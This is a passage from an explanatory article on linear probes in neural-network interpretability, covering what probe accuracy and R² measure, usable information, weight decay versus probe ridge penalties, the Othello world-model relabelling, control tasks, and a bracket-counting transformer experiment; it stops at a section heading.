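# Linear probe accuracy as a measure of how accessible a concept is in a neural network, and how regularisation changes it

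## What a linear probe is and what its score measures

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a concept from a neural network's activations at a given layer. The concept might be a word's part of speech, the nesting depth at some point in a string of brackets, or the presence of a lion in a photograph. Probes are a standard tool in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers usually take a high score to mean that the concept is accessible at that layer, so that the rest of the network could extract it with little extra computation.

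Regularisation is any method that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, most often by holding its weights near zero. In a 2026 experiment on a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models), stronger regularisation raised the network's accuracy on new inputs but lowered the probe score for the quantity the network computes. If probe scores measure accessibility, the network got better at its task while the answer became less accessible inside it. Whether this is a real paradox depends on exactly what the score measures.

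### Fitting a probe

A neural network turns an input $x$ into an output through a series of layers. In the plainest design, each layer multiplies the previous layer's vector by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry:

$$h_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The entries of $h_\ell$ are the activations of layer $\ell$, and the vector is the representation of $x$ at that layer. Transformers have more complicated layers. They also hold a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), so probing one requires choosing a token position as well as a layer.

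The last layer of a classifier is normally just a matrix. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, write the whole network as $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where the encoder $\phi$ produces the final representation and the readout $W$ turns it into one number per possible answer. So the network already ends in a linear reader. A probe is another such reader, which the experimenter attaches at a layer and for a concept of their own choosing:

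1. Freeze the network. Nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Run it on labelled inputs, and store the activations $h$ at the chosen layer together with the label $y$ of each input.
3. Set some of these pairs aside as held-out data.
4. On the remaining pairs, find the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ for which $Wh + b$ best predicts $y$.
5. Score the predictions on the held-out pairs.

If the concept has classes, the probe passes $Wh + b$ through softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The fit minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the right class. If the concept is a number, the fit usually minimises the squared error. Both problems are convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. One concept probed in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is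 the number of brackets still open at each step of a bracket puzzle, from 0 to 10. The probe is a logistic regression (the softmax model above), fitted separately at every layer on 80% of the data, and the score is its accuracy on the other 20%.

Step 3 matters because a representation can have thousands of entries, and a linear model with more inputs than training examples can often fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, warned that probe measurements would be meaningless in that case. The early layers of one image classifier they studied had a few million features, so they fitted those layers' probes on a random subset of the features.

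Alain and Bengio's paper gave linear probes their name and much of their rationale. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two groups who trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which can be placed at many points of a system without disturbing it. They put probes along ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and trained each probe to predict the category. Accuracy climbed from about 1% on the raw input to 69% at the last block they measured, with only one tiny drop. The categories become linearly separable in the middle layers as a by-product of the training objective, which directly requires this only of the final layer.

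### Accuracy and R²

The two usual scores are accuracy, for concepts with classes, and R², for numerical ones. With $n$ held-out examples, predictions $\hat y_i$ and mean label $\bar y$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } \hat y_i = y_i}{n}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the mean. On held-out data, R² can be negative because the probe can do worse than guessing the mean.

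Accuracy measures how often predictions fall on the right side of a boundary, while R² measures how far they are from the true values, so either score can be high when the other is much lower. For example, a concept might have the values +1 and −1, with a single activation that equals 1 or 10 in the positive cases and −1 or −10 in the negative ones, all four equally often. The sign of the activation always gives the class, so accuracy is 100%, but no straight line fits both the near and the far cases, and the best one has an R² of only about 0.60. Conversely, a regression might predict whole-number bracket depths spread evenly from 0 to 10 and miss each by 0.6, as often too high as too low. Its R² is $1 - 0.36/10 = 0.964$, but every prediction is wrong when rounded to the nearest whole number.

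Accuracy and R² also have different baselines. If 90% of the examples belong to one class, a probe can get 90% accuracy while ignoring the activations, whereas the R² of a constant guess is never above zero. Belinkov asks what to make of a probe score of 87.8, which can't be interpreted without something to compare it with. A useful comparison is the same network before training. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% after a few layers of random weights. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed the coordinates of points in a square through random layers and fitted a linear probe to recover them. R² was close to 1 once the layer was about 100 units wide. They also prove that, in the limit of many random features, a linear probe can recover any concept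 that is smooth enough in a certain technical sense. A high score may therefore be due much more to the width of the layer than to what the network learned.

### Present, easy to read, or used

People use a high probe score to support three different claims. The first is that the information is present, so someone with the representation and unlimited computing power could work out the concept. The second is that the information is easy to read. The third is that the network uses it, so changing that part of the representation would change the network's output. Belinkov found all three in the literature, described with words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability", often without definitions. More recently, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes success with a linear probe as the standard way to make precise the claim that a model has "encoded" a feature, but "encoded" could mean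 any of the three.

A probe gives the least support to the claim that the network uses the concept. The experimenter fits the probe after the network has finished training, and the fit doesn't involve the network's output. A representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and there is evidence that networks do contain decodable properties that play no part in their answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore accept probes as evidence that a concept is present and as a way to compare layers, but not as evidence that the network uses the concept. They also reject the inference that a concept is absent because probe accuracy is low. This second warning matters more for the regularisation puzzle, which is about why a score fell.

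### Why presence says little

Presence is the easiest of these claims to support, and it turns out to be nearly empty. The reason is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality: no computation on a message can increase the information it carries about something else. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply it to BERT, a language model from Google. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ some grammatical property, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose that BERT never gives two different sentences the same representation. Then an inverse function exists, and applying the inequality once for BERT and once for the inverse gives

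$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. BERT's representations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

The supposition about BERT was a mild assumption in 2020. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding statement for decoder-only transformers, the type used in most chatbots, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Under mild conditions on the architecture and the random starting weights, different prompts get different final representations with probability one, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, and deliberately chosen weights can still give two prompts the same representation. They also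 ran billions of comparisons across six language models without finding two prompts that shared a representation, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations of a single layer. So any concept that the text determines is present in its representation, whether the model is trained or random.

Alain and Bengio had made the same point by printing a photograph of a lion beside a hex dump, the raw bytes of an image file written out as text. The dump contains more information, but a person would recognise the lion in time to escape only from the photograph. They wrote in the caption, "Computational convenience matters. Not just entropy." According to them, a network's layers discard information but make what remains more convenient to use, so probe accuracy can rise with depth.

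### A worked example

A representation can contain all the information needed to determine a concept without making it convenient for a linear probe to read. The smallest example has two coordinates. Let the representation be $h = (a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1 and all four combinations occur equally often. Let the concept be the product $y = ab$, which is +1 when the coordinates agree and −1 when they differ.

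A linear classifier can't get all four points right. It computes $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and outputs +1 if $s$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. For all four to be right, $s$ must be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its values there add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. But $s$ must also be negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where its values again add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative. A classifier that outputs +1 only when $a + b > 1$ gets every point right except (−1, −1), so the best possible accuracy is 75%.

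Regression does worse. Multiply out the average squared error of a linear prediction, and every cross term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(ab - w_1 a - w_2 b - c)^2 = 1 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + c^2.$$

Any nonzero weight increases the squared error, so the best linear regression always predicts 0. Its error equals the variance of $y$, which gives R² = 0. A linear classifier can still get three out of four points right, so accuracy and R² again differ for the same representation. Zero weights also minimise cross-entropy, so a standard logistic probe assigns probability one half to every point and never finds that classifier.

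Adding the product as a third coordinate gives $h' = (a, b, ab)$, and the weights (0, 0, 1) then give 100% accuracy and R² = 1. The linear scores go from poor to perfect even though the change adds no information and can be undone by deleting the last coordinate.

The map from $(a, b)$ to $(a, ab)$ lets a linear probe read $ab$ perfectly without adding a dimension. The map is also invertible, because $b$ is the product of the two new coordinates. But a linear probe can't compute that product, so for $b$ it can now reach at most 75% accuracy and an R² of 0. In a representation of fixed size, making one concept easier for a linear probe to read can make another harder.

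An invertible change to a representation can alter the best linear probe score only if the change is nonlinear, at least when nothing penalises large probe weights. Rotating or stretching the representation leaves that score the same. If $h' = Ah + c$ with an invertible matrix $A$, a probe with weights $WA^{-1}$ and a shifted bias makes exactly the same predictions from $h'$ as a probe with weights $W$ makes from $h$.

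The network can still use the product when the R² is zero. Since $ab = |a + b| - 1$, two ReLU units in the next layer, one for $a + b$ and one for $-(a+b)$, are enough to compute it. The next layer starts with a linear map, so a later unit needs only one row of weights to read a linearly decodable concept, which is a decent reason to care about linear readers in particular. But the remaining layers together can compute far more than one linear map can.

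### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned "easy to read" into a definition. Their starting point is encryption. An intercepted message in cipher carries, in Shannon's sense, full information about the enemy's plans, and it is useless to anyone who can't break the code. So they fix in advance a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules that the reader may apply, the predictive family. Each rule $f$ takes a representation $z$ and returns a probability distribution $f[z]$ over the values of the concept $Y$. It also returns some distribution $f[\varnothing]$ when it gets no representation at all. (The family must allow the reader to ignore $z$, so that having it never hurts.) The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the family achieves, with the representation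 or without it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big].$$

The usable information is the difference between the two:

$$\text{usable information about } Y \text{ in } Z \;=\; H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only logistic probes, the two can differ, as in the product example. Given $(a, b)$, the best probe always assigns probability one half, so the usable information is zero bits. Given $(a, b, ab)$, it is one bit. The mutual information is one bit in both cases. Computation can therefore increase usable information even though it can't increase mutual information, so the data-processing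 inequality fails for usable information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, similarly use the linear case to describe how a representation that holds a concept in a strongly nonlinear form can have high total information but low linearly usable information.

R² is a special case of this definition. Suppose each rule predicts a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of $z$ and whose variance is fixed at 1/2. The negative logarithm of that density is the squared error plus a constant. The reader's lowest expected squared error is the variance of $Y$ without the representation, and the error of the best linear regression with it. The difference is $R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y)$, so a linear probe's R² is the usable information for one particular reader, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Usable information is also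 practical to estimate. For linear rules with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues show that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, whereas ordinary mutual information is hard to estimate for large vectors.

None of this shows that a probe should be linear. Pimentel and colleagues concluded from their theorem that anyone measuring how much information is present should use the strongest probe available, including nonlinear ones. They granted that ease of extraction was the more interesting question, but said it still lacked a rigorous definition, except possibly the one from Xu and colleagues. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, object to equating "linear" with "easy". Some concepts have a curved boundary that a small nonlinear probe learns easily, and a linear probe with too many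 inputs can overfit. These objections seem right, so a linear probe's score should be described as measuring only how accessible a concept is to a linear probe. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. A network trained with a different regularisation setting is a different model.

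### Weight decay and the ridge penalty

Regularisation in probing work can act on the network or on the probe, and the two are easy to confuse.

Weight decay acts on the network. Training moves the weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little. The usual optimiser is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. In the form that *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) gives, with $\omega$ for the strength of the decay, each step is

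$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon} + \omega W\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction is the step that lowers the loss. The term $\omega W$ shrinks every weight by the same proportion, $\eta\omega$, at each step. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\omega = 1$, a weight that the loss does not affect halves about every 700 steps. With $\omega = 0.01$, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives as a common setting, halving takes about 70,000 steps.

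An older method adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss instead. For plain gradient descent, the two methods are equivalent if the strength is rescaled by the learning rate, and many software libraries have called both "weight decay". Loshchilov and Hutter showed that they differ for Adam-type optimisers. These optimisers also divide the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so weights with large gradients are shrunk less than the rest.

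Weight decay is closely linked to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but reaches high accuracy on new data only much later. In *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a small transformer trained without weight decay learned division modulo 97 almost perfectly on its training examples within a thousand steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on the others. Power and colleagues also compared training methods on another task and found that adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives.

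The ridge penalty acts on the probe. The experimenter adds the squared size of the probe's own weights to the loss of the probe:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y_i - W h_i - b\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

In Bayesian terms, as Immer and colleagues note, such a penalty expresses a prior belief that the probe's weights are small. A moderate $\lambda$ helps against overfitting when activations are many and examples few. A large one makes the reader weaker. (Immer and colleagues call the penalty on their probes "weight decay", which shows how easily the terms slide.)

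Changing $\omega$ means training a new network, with new activations, whereas changing $\lambda$ only changes the probe fitted to the existing activations. The two can still interact, because the effect of the ridge penalty depends on the scale of the activations. For example, if a single activation equals $c \cdot y$, with $y$ either +1 or −1, the best penalised weight is $c/(c^2 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, R² is 0.9999 when $c = 1$. When $c = 0.1$, the probe predicts only half the correct value, so R² falls to 0.75, but accuracy stays at 100% because the signs are still right. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* removes this effect by rescaling each activation to unit variance before fitting the probe. Without rescaling, raising $\omega$ at a fixed $\lambda$ can lower R² merely because the activations got smaller.

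## The Othello board: a concept that linear probes missed until it was relabelled

Low linear probe accuracy is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. The best-known example is a transformer trained on the board game Othello. In 2022, linear probes read the board poorly from its activations, and the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. A year later, another group relabelled the board for the same network, and linear probes reached 99% accuracy.

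### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the current board from the list of moves requires tracking every flip.

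In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc. The network was trained only to predict the next move and was never given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, a quarter of the game tree.

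They then fitted probes at every layer to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. They tried a linear probe and a two-layer probe, which puts one hidden layer of ReLU units between the activations and the answer. For comparison, they fitted the same probes to a copy of the network with random weights. The error rates, in per cent, were:

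| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, trained | Two-layer, random weights | Two-layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Training the network lowered the linear probe's error by only 5 to 7 points, but lowered the two-layer probe's error to 1.7% at layer 7. The two-layer probe barely beat the linear probe on the random network, so its success on the trained network did not come simply from working out the board from the moves.

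Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses what the two-layer probe reads. They took a position, chose one square, and changed the activations $h$ until the probe reported a different state for that square. Each step of the change was

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the desired board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They did this at layer 4 and at every later layer, since changing a single layer leaves later ones with information from before the edit. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting every illegal move it predicted and every legal one it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can reach, the intervention cut the errors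 from 2.59 to 0.06. So the network does use a representation of the board, and in the view of Li and colleagues this representation seemed to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were 90.9% accurate at the earliest point measured and 99.6% accurate at the best one, whereas their accuracy never exceeded 75.0% with the old labels.

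The two labellings differ by a product. For a given square, let $c$ be +1 if it holds a black disc, −1 if it holds a white disc and 0 if it is empty. Let $t$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for empty. A black disc is "mine" exactly when black is about to move, so

$$m = c\,t, \qquad\text{and, because } t^2 = 1, \qquad c = m\,t.$$

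Suppose the network stores $m$ along one direction of its activations and $t$ along another. A linear probe can then read $m$ directly. To read $c$, it would have to multiply two coordinates, and the two-coordinate example in the previous section showed that a linear probe can't do that. On black's turns, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a probe fitted only to those positions would get the same score with either set of labels. The black/white probe fails because it has to use one set of weights for both players' turns.

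This also explains how often the linear probe is wrong. The two labellings agree about which squares are empty, so the probe can still recognise those and makes mistakes only on the colours. If it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc, its accuracy would be 47% plus half of 53%, or 73.5%. The measured accuracy is slightly higher, at 75%, and Li and colleagues got nearly 80%. Some squares probably hold one colour more often than the other, which would make guessing a little easier.

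A two-layer probe can compute the product, because

$$m\,t = \tfrac12\big(|m+t| - |m-t|\big),$$

and each absolute value takes two ReLU units. Four hidden units per square are therefore enough to turn "mine" and "yours" back into black and white. The probe of Li and colleagues could have reached its high accuracy this way, so their measurements and those of Nanda and colleagues are compatible. It was the conclusion about an essentially nonlinear representation that didn't survive.

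In hindsight the new labels are the natural ones, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are sorted into one's own and the opponent's. A network that stores them this way can apply one rule at every turn. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that attend only to every second move, some to the current player's moves and others to the opponent's.

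Nanda and colleagues also repeated the interventions with a simpler method, adding a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer instead of taking many gradient steps. After they changed a disc's owner this way, the network made 0.10 errors per position, slightly fewer than the 0.12 with the older method. When they erased a disc, it made 0.02, compared with 0.11. This is better evidence than any probe accuracy that the network itself uses these directions. They suspect that it also has shortcuts for nearly full boards, because late in a game the right moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions.

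### Later work on the network

The relabelled result has held up well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies layer by layer, and success even with a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. For *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers trained transformers on several variants of the rules, sometimes mixing variants in one network. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" for every variant, though less accurately in early layers and in the mixed networks. In the now usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates a linear board and then uses it to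 predict legal moves.

The most useful addition concerns the old, low score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips. Garg fitted models that never see the network's activations. For each square they know only whether a player has put a disc there, which player did so and how long ago. They predicted black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. A linear probe on the original network scored only 74%, so it gave no evidence at all that the network tracks flips. For "mine" and "theirs" the same kind of baseline was 81%, and the linear probe reached 99%. Garg expresses such results as the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves:

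$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}.$$

This comes to −30% for the old labels and 92% for the new ones. The old labels' score is negative because the probe's 74% accuracy is below the baseline.

### When the probe computes the concept

A strong probe has the opposite problem, because it may find a concept that the network never computed. The Othello board is also a standard example of this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, worked out the board. The interventions and the random network make this unlikely for the board as a whole. But if the network stores "mine" and "yours", the probe computed part of its answer by multiplying what the network stores by whose turn it is.

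The risk is general because a language model's activations almost always determine the text that produced them. A strong enough probe with enough examples can therefore learn any concept that the text determines. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, an early language model, and the 45 part-of-speech tags of a standard collection of English text. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. Nothing in English grammar predicts such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

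| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the two-layer probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it could memorise nearly all the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether ELMo organises words by part of speech. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, although that probe also memorised many of the random tags.

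The advantage of a linear probe is less clear for harder concepts. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word of a sentence depends grammatically. A two-layer probe reached 92.3%, while a bilinear one, the closest thing to a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%. They took the gap as a sign that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. But the two-layer probe scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its selectivity was negative. Adding a ridge penalty raised the selectivity to 6.2 and lowered the accuracy to 90.5%. Regularising a probe can therefore make its score easier to interpret even when it lowers the score.

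Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the concept being probed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels according to a token's position in a chain of reasoning instead of the word, because position is the obvious shortcut for a probe in that setting.

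### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed replacing accuracy with a measure that includes how hard the concept was to learn. Imagine that Alice has the representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a good probe $p$, she could do it in about

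$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

bits, because a label that the probe predicts confidently costs almost nothing to send. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the cost must cover that as well.

One way to include it is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block of $t_1$ labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

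$$t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels and $t_S = n$. A concept that the probe picks up from few examples gets a short code, and one that takes most of the data gets a long code, even if the final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov's other method charges directly for the probe's weights, with a lower price for weights that need little precision. The two methods gave similar results.

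Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags had a shorter code (173 kilobits) than the random ones (302 kilobits). On the next layer, the random tags had an accuracy of 91.9% and a code length of 515 kilobits, compared with 97.5% and 96 kilobits for the real tags. Code length also separates trained from random networks better than accuracy does. When they replaced ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

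A strong probe can also learn the extra product in the Othello network, but it seems to need many more examples to do so. Garg trained nonlinear probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than earlier researchers had used. The probes reached 98% accuracy on "mine" and "theirs" but only 89% on black and white.

### The dispute over probe strength

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. Their case for strong probes rests on a bound. If $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a label $T$ and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the cross-entropy of a probe $q$ that reads the representation $R$, then

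$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one.

They also criticised control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table from words to tags, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. But knowing a language involves memorising, most obviously its words. Control tasks also give each word a fixed random tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting ("love" can be a noun or a verb). They proposed measuring instead how much a strong probe gains from BERT's representation over a vector that encodes only the word itself. For part of speech, BERT beat one standard set of such vectors in only five of eleven languages.

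Others have questioned control tasks because the representation may help the probe memorise random labels, whereas accuracy on those labels is supposed to measure only the probe's own capacity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that queries a language model through prompts got 74% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

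By contrast, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argued in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the dichotomy is valid in information theory. They found that the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang and the word-only comparison of Pimentel and colleagues have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and that the two methods favour much the same probes in practice. Immer and colleagues choose the best probe for each representation, rather than fixing the probe's strength, using a Bayesian criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises needless flexibility. Across 28 tasks, random representations never did better than trained ones. A linear probe was enough for the random representations, while BERT's sometimes needed a nonlinear one.

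Much of this disagreement is about what a score should measure. The bound resolves it if the aim is to estimate total information, but we can learn almost nothing from that quantity about how a network organises a concept. A strong probe can't replace a linear one for measuring accessibility, but the two are most useful together. Without the two-layer probe, Li and colleagues might have decided that the Othello network doesn't track the board, but it was the linear probes' poor results that gave researchers a reason to look for better labels.

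### Three explanations for a low linear score

A linear probe may fail because the information is absent. This is rarely strictly true of transformers, so in practice "absent" means that no probe of reasonable size finds the concept from a reasonable number of examples. The random Othello network is such a case, because the two-layer probe did hardly better on it than the linear one.

If a stronger probe succeeds, the network may encode the concept nonlinearly. Tests with random labels or measures of description length can then show whether the probe learned most of the concept itself rather than reading it from the network. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) recommends trying probes of many sizes and watching for the point at which selectivity starts to fall.

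A badly chosen label produces the same pattern as a nonlinear code, with a low linear score and a high nonlinear one. Only finding a better label reveals the mistake, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The distinction also depends partly on how the concept is described. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear one for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" over black and white therefore includes an intervention as well as higher accuracy, since adding those directions to the activations changes the network's moves in the right way. In the bracket-counting transformer, a multilayer probe recovers the bracket depth that a linear probe reads poorly. This shows that the depth is present,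 but the two scores alone can't show whether the code is nonlinear or the label is bad.

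## The bracket-counting transformer: weight decay lowers the probe score while test accuracy rises

The regularisation puzzle comes from an experiment Yongzhong Xu published in April 2026. Xu trained small transformers to track the nesting depth of brackets, then continued training them with different strengths of weight decay. With the strongest weight decay, the network was slightly more accurate on new strings than with none, but the R² of a linear probe for depth was 0.71 instead of 0.99. Xu concludes that weight decay makes the network re-encode depth in a nonlinear form without losing it. The published numbers fit this explanation, but they also fit some less interesting ones, including one in which depth is encoded exactly as linearly as before and only the activations shrink.

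### The task and the network

The input is a balanced string of 24 brackets, all of one type. The depth at a position is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed, so the depths in "(()())" are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. At every position, the network classifies the depth into one of 13 classes, from 0 to 12, using only the current and earlier brackets.

A companion paper by the same author, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), describes the networks in more detail. Each has two layers, four attention heads per layer, 128 activations per position and about 150,000 weights. The training set has only 50 of the 208,012 balanced strings of this length, and the test set has 5,000. Xu used AdamW with ω = 1, a hundred times a common setting, because weaker weight decay would have made grokking too slow to study. Xu did three runs with different random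 seeds.

All three runs grokked, but when they did so depends heavily on the definition of grokking. At a learning rate of 0.001, test accuracy first reached 95% after 600, 1,000 and 1,400 steps. If grokking means staying at 98% or above for three checks in a row, the same runs took 2,900, 7,500 and 4,400 steps. Xu also trained three networks without weight decay. They memorised the training strings, but none reached 95% on the test strings.

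### Changing the weight decay after grokking

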